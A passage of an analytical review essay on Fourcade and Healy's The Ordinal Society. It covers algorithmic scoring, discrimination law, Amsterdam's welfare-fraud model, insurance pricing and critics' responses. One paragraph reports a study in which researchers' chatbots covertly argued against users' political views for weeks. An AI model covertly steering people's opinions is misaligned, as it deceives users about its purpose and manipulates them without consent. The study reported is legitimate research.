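Fourcade and Healy object to the explanation that comes with a score as much as to the score itself. In *Tales of light and darkness* they argue that algorithms create "moral intuitions about deservingness" that obscure structural inequality. The file of a borrower in group B who pays $2,000 in interest lists her missed bills, but not why people in her group miss more of them. The obvious advice is then to behave better, but they write that the lender's standard of good behavior is "what makes for a profitable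 sale" (p. 248).

Viljoen wonders whether ranking is the real problem. She points out that a digital system that recreates racial inequality is unjust for the same reason as racial inequality without computers. The loan example partly supports her, because the same method would produce no gap if the two groups had the same records. But scoring does contribute to the problem, because it turns past disadvantage into a higher price today and makes that price look like the borrower's own doing.

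### Where discrimination law falls short

*Bringing Society Back In*, the legal scholar Hannah Bloch-Wehba's (2026) review of the book, explains why American law is poorly equipped for this. Equal protection bars intentional discrimination and classification by race. Due process protects people's interest in accurate decisions that they can appeal. Neither would do much for a member of group B, even if the lender were a public agency. The agency would not have classified her by group or meant to harm her, and an appeal would find no error in her score.

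Bloch-Wehba attributes the poor fit to the aim of discrimination law, which was to stop people from being lumped together instead of treated as individuals. Scoring treats everyone as an individual, in ever finer detail, so it can appear to meet that aim. Fourcade and Healy write that the group differences the law "kicks out the door come back in through the window".

The law offers somewhat more protection than this suggests, because American employment law also covers practices that harm a group unintentionally. Under a federal guideline that Kusner and Loftus describe, each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the cheapest loans in the example were jobs, group B's rate of 30% would be only 43% of group A's, which is below that threshold. But an employer can generally defend such a practice as necessary for the business, and a score that predicts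 performance accurately supports that defense. Courts are still deciding how far the law reaches. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes software for screening job applicants, must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age.

Fairness methods also can't determine whether a gap is justified. If software selects more men than women, for example, they only calculate the difference. The researcher Hilde Weerts reached this conclusion in a report for the Dutch human rights institute, described in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*.

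### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair score. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* obtained several versions of the model and described the project in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and hoped to find more real problems while investigating fewer people.

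First, the city had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports' technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, gives figures for the original model. Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, the model flagged 44% of non-Dutch people and 26% of Dutch people. Yet 40% of the Dutch applicants it flagged had done nothing wrong, compared with 33% of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged. Either group could therefore complain of bias. When groups differ in how often their applications contain problems, no imperfect model can equalize every kind of error. Amsterdam chose to equalize the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged.

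By that standard, the original model did badly on recent applications, wrongly flagging people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Engineers reweighted the training data, and most of this gap disappeared. But when the city tried the revised model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding real problems. The city stopped the pilot that November.

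Passing a fairness test before launch evidently guarantees little. But Smart Check is weaker evidence against scoring itself. Because it predicted poorly, it can't show whether accurate scores do harm. Chance could also explain some of the reversal, since the numbers are small once the applications are divided by group and outcome. Privacy law required the city to run the journalists' tests itself, and it couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, who hadn't been fair either, having wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others.

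A council of welfare recipients and advocates had opposed Smart Check on grounds that adjusting the algorithm could not address. It said that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. His question challenges Fourcade and Healy as well as the city, because such an algorithm would help people but would still sort them by their data.

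### New order, old inequalities

Chorev finds an inconsistency throughout *The Ordinal Society*. A wholly new order should create new kinds of inequality, but Fourcade and Healy object that this one reproduces, or at most magnifies, the old inequalities of race and class. She also thinks they neglect a better argument from their 2013 article, which showed that credit scoring led lenders to accept people they used to refuse and then charge them more. In her reading, the book concentrates on the persistence of discrimination without asking how it works once people have been accepted.

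Fourcade and Healy don't answer this question directly, but they say in their reply that statistical methods create new classifications that cut across familiar groups. Their example is an immigrant whom an algorithm labels a security risk after sifting through their social media. Bloch-Wehba reads the book as claiming both that ranking amplifies existing inequality and that it produces new forms of it.

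The claims are compatible, as the loan example shows. A lender that refused everyone in group B would treat all members of that group alike. The lender that uses scores gives 30% of group B its best rate and charges 10% of group A its worst. If the groups are the same size, a quarter of the people paying 20% come from group A. The people paying that rate share a classification situation, but they may not share a neighborhood or history. Group B still does worse on average, but the scores also create a new division within each group.

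The evidence for the old inequality is much better. Bakker and colleagues found that Black Americans whose parents were at the 90th percentile of income had about the same average score as White Americans whose parents were at the 25th. They also sorted young adults into fifths by their 2008 scores and found that the second and fourth fifths were 134 points apart that year and still 122 points apart 12 years later. This persistence could be the kind of lasting position that Fourcade and Healy describe, or it could reflect lasting differences in people's circumstances that the score merely records. The data can't separate the two, so Chorev has good reason to doubt how much of the inequality is new.

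## Whether ranking is a social logic of its own

Ranking could shape society in its own right even if most of the inequality that scores record existed before them. Bonnamy explains this idea by contrast with Zuboff's theory. Both theories start from the data that companies collect, but Fourcade and Healy think measurement is more basic. If they are right, data should matter more for ranking people than for influencing their behavior. Ranking should also spread where nobody profits from personal data, and it should change how organizations use older categories such as age and sex.

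### Steering people or ranking them

In Zuboff's theory, companies end up steering people toward whatever their paying customers want. Viljoen thinks that much writing on digital life, Zuboff's included, overstates this power. She points out that a factory worker clocking in is under more direct control than someone logging on to Facebook, though Facebook has three billion users, more than any factory could hold. She prefers Fourcade and Healy's emphasis on hierarchy because it connects how companies make money from data with how people's chances in life are decided.

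In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) used chatbots to test how well covert steering works. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

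This is awkward for a theory that stresses secrecy, but it is only a partial test. The chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise, and few people may often talk to a chatbot about economic policy. The reported effects are on opinions, whereas Zuboff is mainly concerned with what people do. A *Pokémon Go* player can walk to a sponsored restaurant without changing their opinions. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The covert chatbot hid its purpose but still had to give reasons. An effect of one point is also not always negligible, since a company that moved 100 million users by that much would change a million minds.

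Research on open persuasion is more of a problem for Zuboff. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. Its advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that tailoring a political message to its reader made it little more persuasive than a single generic one. If personal data adds so little, collecting it doesn't give companies much more power to steer people. Advertisers may still profit from knowing whom to approach, but that is sorting, which is closer to Fourcade and Healy's account.

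Yet Fourcade and Healy have moved toward Zuboff. In *Tales of light and darkness* they write that control in an ordinal society "bypasses subjectivity to mold behavior directly", through nudges and the design of the systems people use. Experiments on argument can't refute that claim. They still differ from Zuboff in that they see no single party doing the steering and stress that people experience these systems as freedom. They cite Juan del Nido's study of Uber in Buenos Aires, where drivers and passengers badly wanted the service.

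The Facebook default that doubled public disclosure is good evidence that design can change behavior without persuading anybody. But Facebook changed the setting for everyone, so it didn't need to predict what each user would do or rank them. The evidence that ranking has consequences is firmer, since a credit score changes what people pay. Rankings can also change how people behave, because those who know how they will be judged adjust to it.

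### Rankings without harvested data, and data without rankings

American law schools are the book's example of such adjustment. *U.S. News & World Report* can rank them without tracking anyone online, and no group of deans planned to reduce legal education to one list. Fourcade and Healy (p. 265, quoted in Viljoen) say administrators at first liked seeing their sense of status expressed "in a visible and apparently objective way", but the schools then had to "compete on the dimensions the ranking method values". Schools complain about the rankings and change their plans to suit them.

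This shows that ranking doesn't depend on surveillance, but it doesn't rule out the profit motive, because U.S. News sells the rankings. Public institutions are a better test. Amsterdam had no advertising to sell when it tried to score welfare applicants. Many American courts and parole boards have used COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In *Comment and Reply*, a 2025 exchange with three other sociologists, Fourcade and Healy note that COMPAS relied on a 137-item questionnaire and predicted about as well as novices who were given a few basic facts. Officials evidently adopt scores for reasons other than accuracy, although the vendors still make money.

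Not every state database ranks people, however. Chorev mentions Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, which allowed previously undocumented citizens to receive welfare benefits. An identity number establishes who someone is without ranking them. In their reply to Chorev and other critics, Fourcade and Healy give a new example that fits ranking better. They report that eight leading American colleges announced in 2025 that they would look for evidence of civility in applicants' online debates, which other students score.

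So ranking spreads beyond companies that make their money from personal data, but it is less clear that explaining this requires a new social logic. A college with too many applicants, or a city with too few inspectors, has to decide whom to put first, and Weber had already found a passion for counting in public administration as well as in capitalism. Better tools for this old bureaucratic task would explain a good deal of what Fourcade and Healy describe.

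They also concede that profit explains a lot. In the same reply they call the turn to advertising "the key moment in the development of the modern web", which is close to Zuboff's account. But this concession applies only to the web, and credit scores and law school rankings did not develop out of online advertising.

Cases where ranking and profit conflict are a harder problem for Fourcade and Healy. Viljoen observes that dating apps sell subscriptions that let users pay to make up for a low ranking. Elon Musk, unhappy with the attention his posts were getting, had Twitter's engineers change the algorithm to promote them. If ranking had much authority of its own, companies would hesitate to sell exemptions from it or let an owner override it. In *Tales of light and darkness*, Fourcade and Healy accept that the supposedly open contest tends to give way to one "where money rules".

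Companies also make money from data without ranking anyone. Viljoen's example is the driving data that Tesla collects from its cars. Tesla can use it to make the cars safer, train self-driving software, or sell general findings about how people drive, all without knowing whether one driver is better than another. A driver's own record or standing matters only when Tesla uses the data to set that person's insurance rate, nudge them toward safer habits, or defend itself if they sue. Viljoen doesn't think this contradicts the book, but she finds ranking marginal to much of the business it describes. She has a similar doubt about the book's chapter on finance, where she can't see what meme stocks have to do with ranking people.

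### Why insurers still use categories

Some car insurers offer to record how customers brake and take corners, and to base their prices on the results. Health insurers have tried something similar with devices that track steps and sleep. According to Bonnamy, the book treats insurance as a leading example of prices that are fitted to individuals and continuously adjusted.

In *Unbundling the ordinal society*, Krippner (2025) says that most of this is still hype. Insurers continue to set prices mainly for groups defined by age, sex and marital status, and many have not adopted the new methods at all. She argues that individual scores are hard to combine with a pricing system built on categories. Fourcade and Healy describe a "fusion" of naming and ranking, but Krippner suspects there is often friction between the two, which keeps scores out of some parts of life. She cites *The Revolution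 That Did Not Happen*, a 2022 study by François and Voldoire of car insurance in the 2010s.

Fourcade and Healy answer that insurers had less reason to change because the law let them keep their old categories. Citing a 2024 article by Laurence Barry, they add that the industry is now "catching up fast". Neither side gives the share of drivers whose premiums depend on recorded driving, which would be the most useful figure. The studies Krippner cites on the obstacles date from 2018 to 2022, so they are better evidence about the last decade than about insurers today.

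The legal explanation has some support. In the United States, strong federal rules govern credit, while the states mostly regulate private insurance. The National Organization for Women sued Pennsylvania's car insurers because their prices penalized women who drove few miles. It lost, but the state's regulators later banned pricing by sex, and insurers increasingly counted miles driven, so a measure of behavior partly replaced the banned category. Krippner and Daniel Hirschman point out in *Comment and Reply* that disputes over sex discrimination continued because the other variables still reflected sex.

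Car insurers also use credit scores, which predict claims. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat, whose research Fourcade and Healy cite in the same exchange, found that regulators and the public disliked this practice. They saw driving records as more acceptable because these concern driving. A good position in the credit market therefore helps in the insurance market, as the idea of eigencapital requires, but people's sense of what is relevant can limit how far this advantage carries over.

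### Whether a price list is a ranking

Fourcade and Healy's main answer to Krippner is that prices for categories and scores for individuals are "two sides of the same coin". It isn't an answer they invented for her, since they had called scores and classifications dual in *Categories All the Way Down* eight years earlier. In *Comment and Reply* they demonstrate it with records of car accidents, sorted by sex, location and seat belt use. Among urban women without seat belts, 996 were injured and 7,287 were not. Dividing one number by the other gives a risk factor, and the same can be done for urban men with seat belts:

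Urban women, no seat belt: 996 ÷ 7,287 = 0.137

Urban men, seat belt: 380 ÷ 10,969 = 0.035

With three yes-or-no traits there are eight groups, and an insurer could print their eight factors in a table. It could also compute a score for each person by starting with the safest group and multiplying for every trait that raises the risk. In these records, the multiplier is about 1.89 for being a woman, 2.21 for a rural location and 2.26 for not wearing a seat belt. A rural woman without a seat belt then scores:

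0.035 × 1.89 × 2.21 × 2.26 = 0.33

The table gives her group 0.30, and adjustments for particular combinations of traits make the two methods produce exactly the same results. An insurer can therefore present the same information as prices for groups or as scores for individuals.

The equivalence matters less in practice as the number of traits grows. Thirty yes-or-no traits make more than a billion possible groups, nearly all of them empty, so nobody could fill in the table, but a formula can still score a person whose combination of traits has never occurred before. Krippner and Hirschman also see a social difference. Unmarried women of 20 in the same insurance category have something in common and could organize around it, whereas two people with the same credit score may have reached it in different ways. Fourcade and Healy reply that scores also create groups, and Krippner and Hirschman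 accept that "subprime borrowers" might become one.

Rogers Brubaker, the fifth participant in the exchange, thinks scoring is an alternative to classification. In his view, classification treats differences between people as identity, while scoring treats them as performance. Lenders set minimum credit scores, but these vary. For loans that a person assesses by hand, the mortgage company Fannie Mae alone has six, ranging from 620 to 720 depending on the type of loan. People who fall below one of these minimums don't form a lasting class.

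His version is easier to test, and insurers' continued use of age and sex is evidence against it, at least in that industry. Fourcade and Healy's reply protects their thesis, but if any list of prices is a ranking, an insurer that bases prices on sex supports the theory as well as one that bases them on how customers brake, and no evidence about insurance could count against it.

But in the same exchange they make the more specific claim that the most important feature of modern systems is their continuous collection of data on behavior. This claim is testable because it implies that insurers will replace sex and marital status with records of conduct when technology and law permit. Pennsylvania fits that prediction, but driving-based insurance progressed more slowly in the 2010s than the prediction would suggest.

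Krippner would rather build the theory on unbundling, another of the book's ideas. For example, a customer who buys a vacuum cleaner must also subscribe to the software and give up personal data to get all its functions. She sees larger units being broken up in the same way in finance, citizenship and personal identity, and thinks this can be liberating, as when people online find alternatives to the old categories of gender. Fourcade and Healy respond that digital systems "fragment as a precursor to ranking". But Tesla can separate driving data from the car and sell findings from it without then ranking anything. Unbundling therefore describes the data business better than ranking does. As a theory of society, though, it is even harder to test, since almost any change breaks something into smaller parts.

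In a 2025 review, Michael Sauder suggests reading the book more modestly, as a set of conceptual tools rather than an overarching theory. On that reading, slow change in insurance barely weakens ideas such as eigencapital. But Fourcade and Healy can't rely on the tools alone, because they named a whole society after ranking and defend the name as describing "something real".

### Mexico, Brazil and South Africa

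In *Varieties of ordinal societies*, Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra questions whether *The Ordinal Society*'s account applies outside the United States. He notes that Mexicans and Brazilians use Facebook more per head than Americans do, and that WhatsApp is practically the public communication system in both countries. They accept the same exchange of data for free services. Yet he thinks it unclear whether their middle classes live with their scores as Americans do, or get as much from a good digital record. If they don't, then collecting data doesn't by itself produce an ordinal society, and the outcome must depend heavily on local banks, laws and ideas about merit.

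Migozzi (2025), in *From the subprime to the premium, from California to fascism?*, calls *The Ordinal Society* Western-centric but says its concepts guided his research in South Africa. He began fieldwork on housing there in 2015, expecting to study prices and segregation, but found that everyone from township estate agents to bankers kept talking about credit scores. Bad scores shut people out of mortgages in a country that had made home ownership part of the remedy for apartheid. Migozzi describes scoring there as a new and racialized form of sorting, after decades in which the state had classified people by race.

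This supports the narrower idea of a classification situation more than that of an ordinal society. It shows that credit scores matter a great deal in South African housing, and Pardo-Guerra already accepts that they matter in Latin America. Fourcade and Healy suggest that in poorer countries ranking may spread more through politics and the delivery of state benefits than through advertising. That would help their case against a purely commercial explanation, but they give no figures.

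### A diagnosis without a remedy

The book ends by saying that life in the ordinal society "may well be unbearable" (p. 285), but doesn't say what anyone should do about it. This is Viljoen's greatest difficulty with the book. She can't tell whether Fourcade and Healy object to inequality, to the claim that it is deserved, or to the loss of spontaneity when software organizes everything. Each would call for a different response. She also worries that a general attack on measurement could weaken faith in government, when a regulatory state may be the only institution big enough to restrain the technology companies.

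In *Tales of light and darkness*, Fourcade and Healy say they set aside moral indignation and detailed policy to explain how these systems make inequality look deserved. They also think resistance is difficult because people like the systems, which are everywhere, and because individuals busy improving their own positions find it hard to act together. Campaigns against particular systems sometimes succeed, they add, but a unified challenge is hard to imagine.

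The Ordinal Society ends with a severe verdict, and readers need to know exactly what is unbearable before they can judge whether it is true. This makes the book harder to defend on the grounds that sociologists can reasonably explain something without prescribing a cure. Its pessimism about collective action is also open to question. Chorev points to Black Lives Matter and the Palestinian solidarity movement, which both drew many people from outside the groups they defended. In Fourcade and Healy's own account of Pennsylvania, women's organizations lost in court but still got the pricing rule changed.

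*Comment and Reply* is more practical. It discusses the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which it says gives people the right to have automated decisions explained and to challenge them. It also describes an emerging field of experts who check whether automated methods work, much as regulators check food and drugs. Such checks could have kept a tool as weak as COMPAS out of the courts, but they would do less for a borrower whose low score is accurate.
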